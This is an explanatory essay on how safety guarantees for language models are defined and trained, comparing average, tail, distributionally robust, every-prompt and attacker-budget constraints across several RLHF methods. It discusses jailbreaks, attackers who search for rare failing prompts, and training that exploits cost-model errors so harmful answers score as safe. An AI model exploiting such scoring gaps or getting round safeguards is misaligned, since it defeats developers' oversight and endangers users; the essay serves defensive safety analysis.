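# Safety constraints for language models: typical prompts versus worst-case prompts

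## What does a safety constraint over prompts require?

A safety constraint for a language model is a limit on how often, or how badly, the model may misbehave. Most prompts are harmless, but a few call for answers that could get people hurt, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Developers train their models to refuse those prompts, but the training is imperfect, so a developer who wants to promise something about safety usually promises a low rate of harmful answers. That rate has to be defined over some set of prompts, usually the traffic the developer expects from ordinary users.

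Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for prompts on which the model fails, and a single one may be enough. Engineers who design buildings to withstand earthquakes and banks that hold risky portfolios had already faced a similar problem, because good results on average don't rule out a rare disaster. Much of the vocabulary for comparing safety promises about language models comes from the mathematics developed in those fields.

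### Prompts, answers and harm scores

For each prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and the software then samples one answer according to those probabilities. The same prompt may therefore get a refusal the first time and a full reply the second.

A safety constraint also requires a way to decide which answers are harmful. Research on safety training usually uses a second model for this, the cost model, which learns from human judgments to give each pair of prompt x and answer y a harm score C(x, y). A threshold separates the safe pairs from the harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at zero, so a pair is safe exactly when C(x, y) ≤ 0.

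Such scores enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it towards answers that receive high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Safe RLHF, a widely used variant, adds a cap on the average harm score.

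An average harm score can be misleading even without an attacker. Peng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two prompts, with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is well under the threshold, yet one of the answers is harmful. Counting the answers that cross the threshold avoids this problem, because a very safe answer then counts the same as a barely safe one.

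The basic quantity is the harm probability h(x), the chance that one sampled answer to prompt x is harmful. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many answers to x and calculate the fraction that are harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), who call h(x) the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many prompts have a harm probability above zero but below 0.01. Some of these prompts were attacks that appeared to fail because the model refused nearly every time.

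Two distributions of prompts matter as well. The deployment distribution, P, gives the probability of each prompt in ordinary use. The shifted distribution, Q, describes the prompts that actually arrive once users, including attackers, have changed what they send. For either one, the average harm is

H(P) = Σ P(x) · h(x), or H(Q) = Σ Q(x) · h(x),

where the sum runs over all prompts.

Chance therefore affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples. An attacker can choose the prompt, but the answer is still sampled at random, so the attacker can only ask again and hope for a different one.

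### Five kinds of requirement

Let ε be the largest amount of harm that a developer will accept, say one in a thousand. An *expected constraint* applies this limit to the average over ordinary traffic:

H(P) ≤ ε.

A *tail constraint* applies it to the worst small share s of the prompts drawn from P. Rank the prompts by h(x), keep the worst 1%, or whatever share s stands for, and average over those alone. The result is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that came out of finance. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives a formula for it that computers handle well. In the present notation the constraint reads

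CVaR(s) = min over c of { c + (1/s) · average of max(0, h(x) − c) } ≤ ε,

where the average is over P and c acts as an adjustable cut-off for the tail.

A *distributionally robust constraint* drops the assumption that anyone knows the right distribution. The developer names a collection U of distributions, the ambiguity set, and the limit has to hold for all of them:

H(Q) ≤ ε for every Q in U.

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the search for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in such a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older traditions. Stochastic programming optimizes an average under one distribution, which is assumed to be known. Robust optimization optimizes for the worst single event and ignores how likely that event is, which can make it too conservative in practice.

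An *every-prompt constraint* follows robust optimization and ignores probabilities:

h(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.

What an every-prompt constraint guarantees depends on which prompts it covers. Peng and colleagues define a model as "critically safe" if all its possible answers to the prompts in a dataset score zero or less. This is an every-prompt constraint with ε = 0, but it doesn't cover prompts outside the dataset, including new ones.

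An *effort-bounded constraint* starts from the attacker. Let S(A) be the probability that attacker A gets at least one harmful answer over a whole campaign of attempts. The requirement is

S(A) ≤ ε for every attacker A whose effort is at most B,

where the budget B may be an amount of money, time, skill or access. This is the form closest to how locks and safes get their ratings, and people have begun to measure language models in the same units. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no reusable method below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for less than $300. The low figures are firm, since someone did break those models. The $14,000 figure is weaker evidence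 for a constraint, because the constraint covers every attacker with that budget and FAR.AI could only try some of the possible attacks.

### Which requirements imply which

The every-prompt constraint implies the expected, tail and distributionally robust constraints at the same ε, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The tail constraint implies the expected constraint, because the average over the worst prompts is at least the average over all prompts. As the share s shrinks from 1 towards 0, CVaR rises from the average over all prompts to the worst case.

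A distributionally robust constraint implies the expected constraint if P belongs to the ambiguity set U, which it normally does. How much more it implies depends on the size of the set. The two constraints are identical if U contains only P, while a U that contains every possible distribution gives the every-prompt constraint, because some of those distributions put all their weight on one prompt. The tail constraint is also a distributionally robust constraint, since Rockafellar shows that CVaR, like every risk measure that obeys a short list of consistency rules, equals the worst average over some set of alternative distributions. For the worst share s, that set contains all distributions under which no prompt is more than 1/s times as likely as under P (this ratio of likelihoods is called the density ratio). A tail constraint on the worst 1% of prompts therefore covers any shift that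 makes no prompt more than 100 times as likely.

Because harm probabilities are never negative, meeting the weaker expected constraint at ε also guarantees the stronger tail constraint, but only at the looser limit ε/s. The tail limit is equally strict only when the average harm probability is exactly zero, and even then the guarantee covers only the prompts that P can produce.

An every-prompt constraint does not always imply an effort-bounded one, because attackers can try again. Suppose h(x) is at most 0.001 for every prompt, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. If the answers are independent samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An every-prompt constraint therefore gives useful protection against a persistent attacker only when ε is small compared with one over the number of attempts the budget allows. An effort-bounded constraint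 implies the expected constraint as long as the attacker can find ordinary prompts within the budget, which is nearly always the case. It does not cover prompts that take more effort than B to find.

### One prompt in a million

Suppose one prompt makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic and always yields a harmful answer, and no other prompt ever yields one. In symbols, P(x) = 0.000001 for the bad prompt, and h(x) is 1 for that prompt and 0 for the rest.

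The average harm is 0.000001. The 99.9th percentile of h(x) is 0, so a developer who checks that 99.9% of traffic is safe finds nothing wrong. CVaR over the worst 0.01% of prompts is the average harm within that slice of traffic. The bad prompt fills one hundredth of the slice and harmless prompts fill the rest, so CVaR is 0.01. The worst-case harm is 1.

With a limit of ε = 0.001 throughout, the same model gets these results:

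| Requirement | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, over P | 0.000001 | Pass |
| Tail, worst 1% of prompts | 0.0001 | Pass |
| Tail, worst 0.01% of prompts | 0.01 | Fail |
| Distributionally robust, density ratio up to 100 | 0.0001 | Pass |
| Distributionally robust, density ratio up to 10,000 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Every-prompt | 1 | Fail |
| Effort-bounded, 100 attempts, blind guessing only | 0.0001 | Pass |
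| Effort-bounded, one attempt, bad prompt already public | 1 | Fail |

The tail and distributionally robust rows match in pairs because they are the same requirement in two notations. The effort-bounded rows are less stable. An attacker who can only draw prompts at random from ordinary traffic needs a million attempts on average to find the bad prompt, but once somebody posts it on a forum, everyone else needs only one. The effort-bounded guarantee then no longer holds, even though the model and its average over P have not changed.

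Now compare a second model with the same average harm, but spread evenly, so that h(x) = 0.000001 for every prompt. Its worst case is also 0.000001, so an attacker needs about a million attempts whatever the prompt, and no forum post can help. The two models differ greatly in security, but the expected constraint cannot distinguish them.

Some tail constraints cannot distinguish the two models either, because researchers use the word "tail" for different things. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool prompts and sampled answers into one distribution of harm scores. If each answer simply counts as harmful or not, the worst 0.01% of that pool averages 0.01 for both models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the worst share of the answers to each prompt separately and then average over prompts.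 With the same labels, this gives 0.01 for the model with evenly spread harm and only 0.000001 for the model with the one disastrous prompt, which is the reverse of what a defender against attackers would want. Both methods address the real problem of rare bad samples, but a reader who sees "CVaR" in a safety claim has to check whether it refers to the worst prompts, as in the definition above, the worst answers to each prompt, or the worst answers pooled across all prompts.

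### Jailbreaks, attackers and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The bad prompt in the example is a jailbreak if the developer tried to block that kind of harmful answer. Jailbreaks can unlock anything from minor misbehaviour to a wide range of dangerous help, and h(x) does not reflect this difference. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, observed in July 2026 that AI companies and governments had no agreed framework for describing the severity of a jailbreak.

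A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in some domain, though studies define "most" differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on filters that screen conversations, required testers to get answers to all eight target questions, each about as detailed as an undefended model's. Nobody managed this in more than 1,700 hours. A technique that answered seven of the eight would not have counted, so the filters could still have let through a good deal of harmful information.

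Attackers also differ in how they search for attacks. An adaptive attacker designs attacks with knowledge of the defence and learns from failed attempts. Jones and colleagues studied the simpler, non-adaptive case. They had a model write 100,000 prompts from one fixed instruction, each independently of the others. A defence that does well against these prompts may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

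The choice between requirements became a political matter in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed it knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The government's letter gave no details, so this account of its reasons comes only from Anthropic. The company replied that the method was narrow and that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer currently. Its own aim was an effort-bounded standard, to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) listed ensuring that the models cannot be jailbroken as one of the ways forward, which would be an every-prompt standard, but added that this may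 be impossible.

A model that refuses every request meets all five requirements with ε = 0, but it is useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are legitimate and safe to answer, keeps developers from adopting the strictest requirement on the list. Anthropic acknowledged in the same statement that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of the company's filters withstood thousands of hours of attempts at a universal jailbreak but refused far too many requests.

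Most published guarantees for language models still hold only in expectation. They limit H(P), but the people a safeguard most needs to stop can choose Q. How much of the guarantee still holds under the Q they choose, and what would everyone else lose under a stronger one?

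## What do guarantees over typical prompts promise?

Much of the work on safety guarantees for language models builds on one method, Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score over a set of training prompts. Later methods tighten that limit by penalizing each harmful answer separately, adding a statistical test, comparing whole distributions of harm scores, or fixing the penalty in advance. Some are explicitly designed for rare disasters or jailbreaks. Whether a method protects against the worst case depends on what it limits and over which prompts.

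### A price on harm

A refusal can be both the safest answer to a question and the least helpful one, so annotators choosing the better of two answers may not know which quality to reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, R(x, y). The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model, C(x, y), and the labels set the zero point of its scale, so that harmful answers should score above zero and safe ones below.

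The original goal was strict. Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt from the training distribution, D. Reinforcement learning works with samples and averages, which makes such a requirement hard to enforce, so they settled for a limit on the average:

average of C(x, y) over prompts from D and sampled answers ≤ −d,

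where d is an adjustable margin. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the limit by acting as a price on harm. Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d, so that the limit reads J_C ≤ 0. The training problem is then

min over models, max over λ ≥ 0 of { −J_R + λ · J_C }.

Training alternates between two steps. One moves the model towards answers with a high reward minus λ times the cost. The other updates the price by the rule

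ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α sets the speed and a moving average of recent costs stands in for the true J_C. The price rises while the model is over the limit. Once the average drops below the limit, the price falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they attacked the latest version and added to the training set the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Crowdworkers labelled those answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on the cost model being right. The figures are specific to the evaluation prompts, which combined questions written for the 14 harm categories, held-out questions from public datasets, and a tenth of the team's own attacks. D is a similar mixture, with far more dangerous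 questions than ordinary traffic. That is sensible for training, but it means an average over D doesn't estimate H(P), the average harm in ordinary use.

The approach is still current. *BeaverTails* (2023), whose dataset several later methods use, describes the same kind of adjustable multiplier. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the multiplier when the model answers instead of during training. In the simplest version, the software samples several complete answers from an unchanged model and picks the one with the highest R − λC. To set λ, the developer searches for the value at which the average cost on a small calibration set of prompts just meets the limit. The search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ grows. The limit still applies only to an average, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that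 the calibration may suffer if its prompts differ from those in deployment.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

In the earlier example with harm scores of −10 and 5, the safe answer offsets the harmful one. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", and it affects training as well as testing. Because the average score is already below zero, the multiplier falls, and training puts less and less weight on harm scores, including the score of the harmful answer.

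If every safe answer scores −10 and every harmful one scores 5, the average meets a limit of zero even when two thirds of all answers are harmful. A limit of −3 would still allow nearly 47% to be harmful. Safe RLHF's limit is therefore weaker than the expected constraint H(P) ≤ ε, which counts harmful answers.

Peng and colleagues reproduced the problem in practice. They selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on those prompts.

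Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with the rectified cost max(0, C). Every safe answer now scores exactly zero and cannot offset anything. A quantity that is never negative has an average of zero only if it is zero everywhere, so the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues gave up is equivalent to

average of max(0, C(x, y)) = 0.

RePO turns this into a penalty:

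min over models, max over λ ≥ 0 of { −J_R + β · KL + λ · average of max(0, C(x, y)) },

where β · KL is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model can give any harmful answer to a prompt from D, the inner maximum is infinite, and the minimization rules that model out. If it can give none, the penalty is zero whatever λ is. For the scores −10 and 5, the rectified average is 2.5, so the pressure on the harmful answer continues.

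This λ resembles a Lagrange multiplier but never decreases, because the rectified average is never negative. In each batch, the algorithm trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone and weighs reward against cost only for the unsafe ones.

Although the equivalence is exact, training can only approximate it. A language model normally gives every possible string of words at least a tiny probability, so the rectified average never quite reaches zero, and the inner maximum would be infinite for every model. RePO avoids this by capping λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. With the cap, training pushes the model strongly towards safety but doesn't guarantee it.

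Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also limits expected harm but learns directly from preference data:

| Model | Training | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
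| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the safest models by both measures without reducing helpfulness. But even the cost model that guided training classified about 4% of the Alpaca answers and 9% of the Llama answers as unsafe, so neither model came close to satisfying the theorem's constraint.

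GPT-4 found many more, but its figures are not directly comparable with the cost model's because the two graded answers to different sets of prompts. GPT-4 graded answers to four outside collections of dangerous or controversial instructions, plus 100 prompts from the main test set. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on the outside collections, saying it might be inaccurate for prompts with a different distribution.

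### How certain is the average?

Any check of an average relies on a sample, and a model can pass by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, put a limit on how often that may happen. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training part and a test part. During training it applies a deliberately pessimistic limit,

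sample average of C + K · (sample standard deviation of C) ≤ τ,

where τ is the real limit on the average cost and K is a safety margin, which grows with the confidence required and shrinks with the amount of data. The finished model then answers the m prompts in the test part, and the software computes an upper bound on the true average:

U = sample average of C + t · (sample standard deviation of C) / √m,

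where t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U ≤ τ, the developer receives the model. Otherwise the result is "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because the developer can keep the old model.

The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a probability δ of returning a model whose true average cost is above τ. If δ is 0.1, no more than one in ten runs of the whole procedure on fresh data should return such a model. This does not mean that 90% of answers are safe, or that any particular conversation is. The test also uses raw costs, so safety compensation remains, and a model whose answers score −10 and 5 in equal numbers would pass easily given enough test data.

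The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually reasonable for large samples, but less so when the danger lies in rare, extreme costs. For instance, a prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in a test set of 4,000 prompts. If it doesn't appear, it affects neither the sample average nor the standard deviation. A larger assumption is that prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment. Chittepu and colleagues state this openly and note that it may fail, for example because users rephrase their requests to evade detection.

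In their main test of the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. None of the runs returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result is just enough to support the 10% claim. However, every candidate model passed the final test, so the experiment provides no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

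A second experiment, on Llama3.2-3B, used five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, though each result comes from a single run. The pessimistic training also seems to help regardless of the guarantee. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

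### Limits on the tail

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues consider the whole distribution of harm scores rather than just the average. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), ranks the pooled scores of all answers from lowest to highest. The quantile Q(q) is the score a fraction q of the way up this ranking, so Q(0.9) separates the worst 10% of answers from the rest.

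A new model is better than a reference model in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its Q(q) is no higher at any rank. Whatever level of harm one picks, the new model is then no more likely than the old one to exceed it. This is a much stronger property than a lower average, but it is also hard to train for directly. RAD instead requires a minimum amount of improvement, κ:

G = ∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

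The weights w(q) determine which ranks matter most and define a spectral risk measure, ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, which is a weighted average of the quantiles. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and weights on the worst 10% alone give CVaR. To make G usable in training, RAD treats it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and smooths the solution so it has a gradient. A Lagrange multiplier then enforces the limit, as in Safe RLHF.

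G counts only the ranks at which the new model is better. Let B be the same integral over the ranks at which it is worse. The exact guarantee is

risk of the new model ≤ risk of the reference model − κ + B.

The full improvement of κ therefore follows only if B is zero, which the constraint does not require. Chittepu and colleagues state that B typically approaches zero towards the end of training.

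A made-up case shows why B matters. Suppose every answer from the reference model scores 0, while the new model scores −20 (very safe) on 99% of answers and 100 (disastrous) on the remaining 1%. With equal weights, G is 19.8, above the κ of 10 that the experiments use, even though the reference model never gave a disastrous answer. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of answers doesn't solve the problem, because G is then 18, B is 10, and CVaR still improves from 0 to −8. That tail consists of the 1% of disastrous answers and another 9% that are very safe, and the safe ones more than offset the disasters. Safety compensation can therefore occur inside the tail too.

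The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and the BeaverTails data, with three training runs for each choice of weights. Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of prompts that its creators designed to draw out harmful answers, and which played no part in training. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini decided whether RAD's answer or Safe RLHF's was less harmful:

| Weights in RAD | Safe answers on BeaverTails, by cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
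|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Rising, power curve | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Rising, Wang distortion | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

Safe RLHF gave 93% safe answers on BeaverTails, so five of the seven versions beat it. The CVaR version had lower tail risk than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as expected, since it considers only the worst 10% of answers.

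On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions have the clearest leads, at about 10 and 8 percentage points. CVaR's lead of under 4 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. These results are some evidence that focusing on the tail helps on unfamiliar harmful requests. But the figures come from comparing pairs of answers, so they do not show how often a model gives harmful ones. An answer can win by being the less harmful of two harmful answers, and a tie may mean that both models failed. The prompts were also fixed in advance rather than adapted to attack RAD.

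### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with the adjustable multiplier, which they consider unstable and hard to tune. They fix λ and maximize

J_R − λ · max(0, average cost − d),

where d is now the limit on the average cost. The formula resembles RePO's but applies the rectification after averaging, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Costs here run from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as safe. If d is 0.5, two answers that score 0.05 and 0.9 average 0.475 and incur no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say plainly that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

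Their theorem concerns the model that maximizes this formula. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, that model earns at least as much reward as the best model within the limit, and its average cost is at most d + ε. The best model within the limit incurs no penalty, so its total equals its reward, which the proof assumes is at least zero. A model that exceeds the limit by more than ε has a total below R_max − λε, which is at most zero, so it cannot be the maximizer. The theorem also allows negative rewards, but for those the proof requires λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

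"Certifiable" thus refers to the ideal solution of a training problem, which actual training only approximates. Pandit and colleagues also choose a moderate λ by experiment rather than calculating it from R_max. When they raised λ to 30, all the answers in that experiment scored as safe, including those to jailbreak prompts, but many became much less helpful.

The other half of the method is a new cost model. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings distort the cost model in Safe RLHF. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. In a simplified calculation, about five answers are enough to give a safe answer a positive cost merely because others are safer. They also found that the old cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it scored a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe.

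They therefore trained a classifier directly on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs labeled safe or unsafe. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96 on answers from two models. On the same answers, human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92, and Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

The new model answered 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts safely, against 22 for Safe RLHF, though it had not seen these prompts in training. This is the most direct evidence about attacks in any of these papers, but the new cost model scored the answers, and the prompts came from the same curated collection as its training data. Human judges, who compared answers to 1,172 prompts, favored the new model less strongly. They preferred it for harmlessness in 59% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, with ties counted as half. Pandit and colleagues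 acknowledge that their models may not remain safe as jailbreaks evolve.

### Prompts outside the data

Two models could respond identically to every prompt in D but differ on an attack prompt outside D, which the first refuses and the second answers in full. Both would have the same average cost, rectified cost and quantiles, and they would get the same result in HC-RLHF's final test. None of these training methods can distinguish the two models, however strict the limit, because every quantity the methods use is measured on prompts drawn from D.

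Training on D changes how a model responds to other prompts, usually for the better, as the results on HarmBench and the unseen jailbreaks suggest. But those results cover only the prompts tested, and the theorems don't extend them to any others. RAD's limit on the worst 10% of answers also applies only to prompts from D, and those answers may all be milder than the answer to one prompt that D lacks. Even for rare prompts inside D, the limit covers only prompts becoming up to ten times as likely, while an attacker who sends a one-in-a-million prompt every time makes it a million times as likely.

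*Certifiable Safe RLHF* contains one result that holds for any single prompt. The software samples N answers and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for cost above a limit d. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty is large enough, the chosen answer's cost is at most d + ε. With N = 10, more than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, against about 60% for Safe RLHF. An attack that makes all ten candidates harmful would still succeed. An attack could also succeed with a harmful answer that gets a low score from the cost model, because the guarantee limits only that score.

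All the other guarantees share this dependence on a learned score, and the scores are often wrong. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, which they trained and tested on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.83% of answers as safe or harmful and agreed with human rankings 70.44% of the time. Pandit and colleagues' classifier passed 898 of their own model's answers to 1,000 random prompts, and human experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. A larger test set makes HC-RLHF's estimate of the average score more precise but does not correct such errors. If the cost model gives low scores to some type of harmful answer, the estimate will still understate the harm.

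Training can make scoring errors more harmful, because it rewards answers that score well even when the score is wrong. Peng and colleagues had to tune their settings to keep models from producing meaningless text that scored well on both the reward and cost models. Meaningless text is easy to notice, but a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe may not be. None of these methods penalizes such an answer, and if it is also helpful, training makes it more likely.

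## How much can a change in the prompts weaken a guarantee?

Suppose a developer has measured H(P), the average harm over ordinary traffic, without any error. Then attackers arrive, and the prompts start to follow the shifted distribution Q. The model hasn't changed, so each prompt x still has the same harm probability h(x). Only the weights in the average are different:

H(Q) − H(P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · h(x).

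The developer can't calculate this sum without knowing both Q and the value of h(x) for every prompt. But limiting the distance between Q and P also limits the sum, and statisticians have many ways to measure that distance. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) collects inequalities that turn such a distance into a limit on an average. The proofs are short here because h(x) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1.

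### Four ways to measure the shift

*Total variation* (TV) is the share of traffic that has to move from some prompts to others to turn P into Q. It equals the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all prompts that have become more common. The bound is

H(Q) ≤ H(P) + TV.

The bound follows from the sum for H(Q) − H(P). Prompts that have become rarer add nothing positive, and each prompt that has become more common adds at most Q(x) − P(x), because h(x) is at most 1. The bound covers the case where all the shifted traffic moves from harmless prompts to prompts on which the model always fails. If 10% of users change the subject, the limit rises by 0.1, which is a hundred times the ε of 0.001 from the earlier example. Total variation is therefore useful only when the shift is smaller than the rate of harm a developer can accept.

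A cap M on the *density ratio* means that no prompt becomes more than M times as likely, so Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up gives

H(Q) ≤ M · H(P).

The bound can therefore remain useful at a large M if the model is very safe on ordinary traffic, but it becomes useless once M reaches 1/H(P). It is also fragile, because M depends only on the prompt whose share grows by the largest factor. If a news event makes one harmless question 10,000 times as common, M rises to 10,000 even though the risk of harm has not increased.

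The *chi-square divergence*, χ² = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)², averages over the changes in all prompts, so one prompt has less influence. With V for the variance of h(x) under P, the bound is

H(Q) ≤ H(P) + √(χ² · V).

To prove the bound, we can subtract the constant H(P) from every h(x) without changing H(Q) − H(P), because P and Q both sum to 1. The difference is then the average, under P, of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) times (h(x) − H(P)). Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to this average gives the bound. A developer who knows only H(P) can replace V with H(P) · (1 − H(P)), the largest possible variance. The bound is then useless once χ² reaches about 1/H(P).

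The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)), is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the shifted traffic. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The bound comes from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function φ:

average of φ under Q ≤ KL + ln(average of e^φ under P).

To see why, keep only the prompts that Q can produce, and rewrite the average on the right as an average under Q of e^φ · P/Q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which here equals the average of φ under Q minus KL. Now set φ = t · h(x) for some positive number t. Because h(x) lies between 0 and 1, e^(t·h) is at most 1 + (e^t − 1) · h, so

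H(Q) ≤ (1/t) · [KL + ln(1 + (e^t − 1) · H(P))].

The developer can choose whichever t gives the lowest limit. No choice helps once KL reaches ln(1/H(P)).

These bounds can differ greatly for the same shift. The earlier model has one bad prompt, which makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic. In one scenario, homework questions grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic and everything else shrinks in proportion. In the other, an attacker sends only the bad prompt.

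| Measure | Size of homework shift | Limit on average harm | Size of attack shift | Limit on average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Density ratio | 2 | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chi-square | 0.11 | 0.00033 | 999,999 | 1 |
| KL | 0.044 nats | 0.0058 | 13.8 nats | 1 |

For the homework shift, the density ratio gives the best limit, about 50,000 times lower than the one from total variation. For the attack, all four bounds give 1. That is also the true value, since every answer the attacker gets is harmful, so no proof could give a lower limit. The KL divergence of the attack is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which is roughly the information in twenty coin flips. That is all an attacker has to learn to go from guessing at random to hitting the bad prompt every time.

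The second model from the earlier example had the same average harm as the first, but spread evenly over all prompts. Its variance V is zero, so the chi-square bound gives H(Q) = H(P), even for the attack. The total variation and density-ratio bounds use only the average, so they cannot distinguish the two models. However, V is hard for a developer to estimate because it depends on rare failures that testing tends to miss.

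### A few attackers among many users

Attackers normally share a model with a much larger number of ordinary users. Suppose the model receives 10 million prompts a day and, without attackers, gives 10 harmful answers. Now let 0.1% of the prompts come from attackers who succeed half the time. The 9,990,000 ordinary prompts still yield about 10 harmful answers, and the attackers' 10,000 prompts yield 5,000 more, for a total of about 5,010. In general, if attackers send a share a of the traffic and their prompts follow a distribution A, then

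H(Q) = (1 − a) · H(P) + a · H(A).

Average harm over all traffic is 501 times higher than before, but still only 0.000501. A developer with a limit of ε = 0.001 would therefore pass, even after measuring real traffic that includes the attackers. Each attacker's prompt has a 50% chance of success, and an attacker can try again if it fails.

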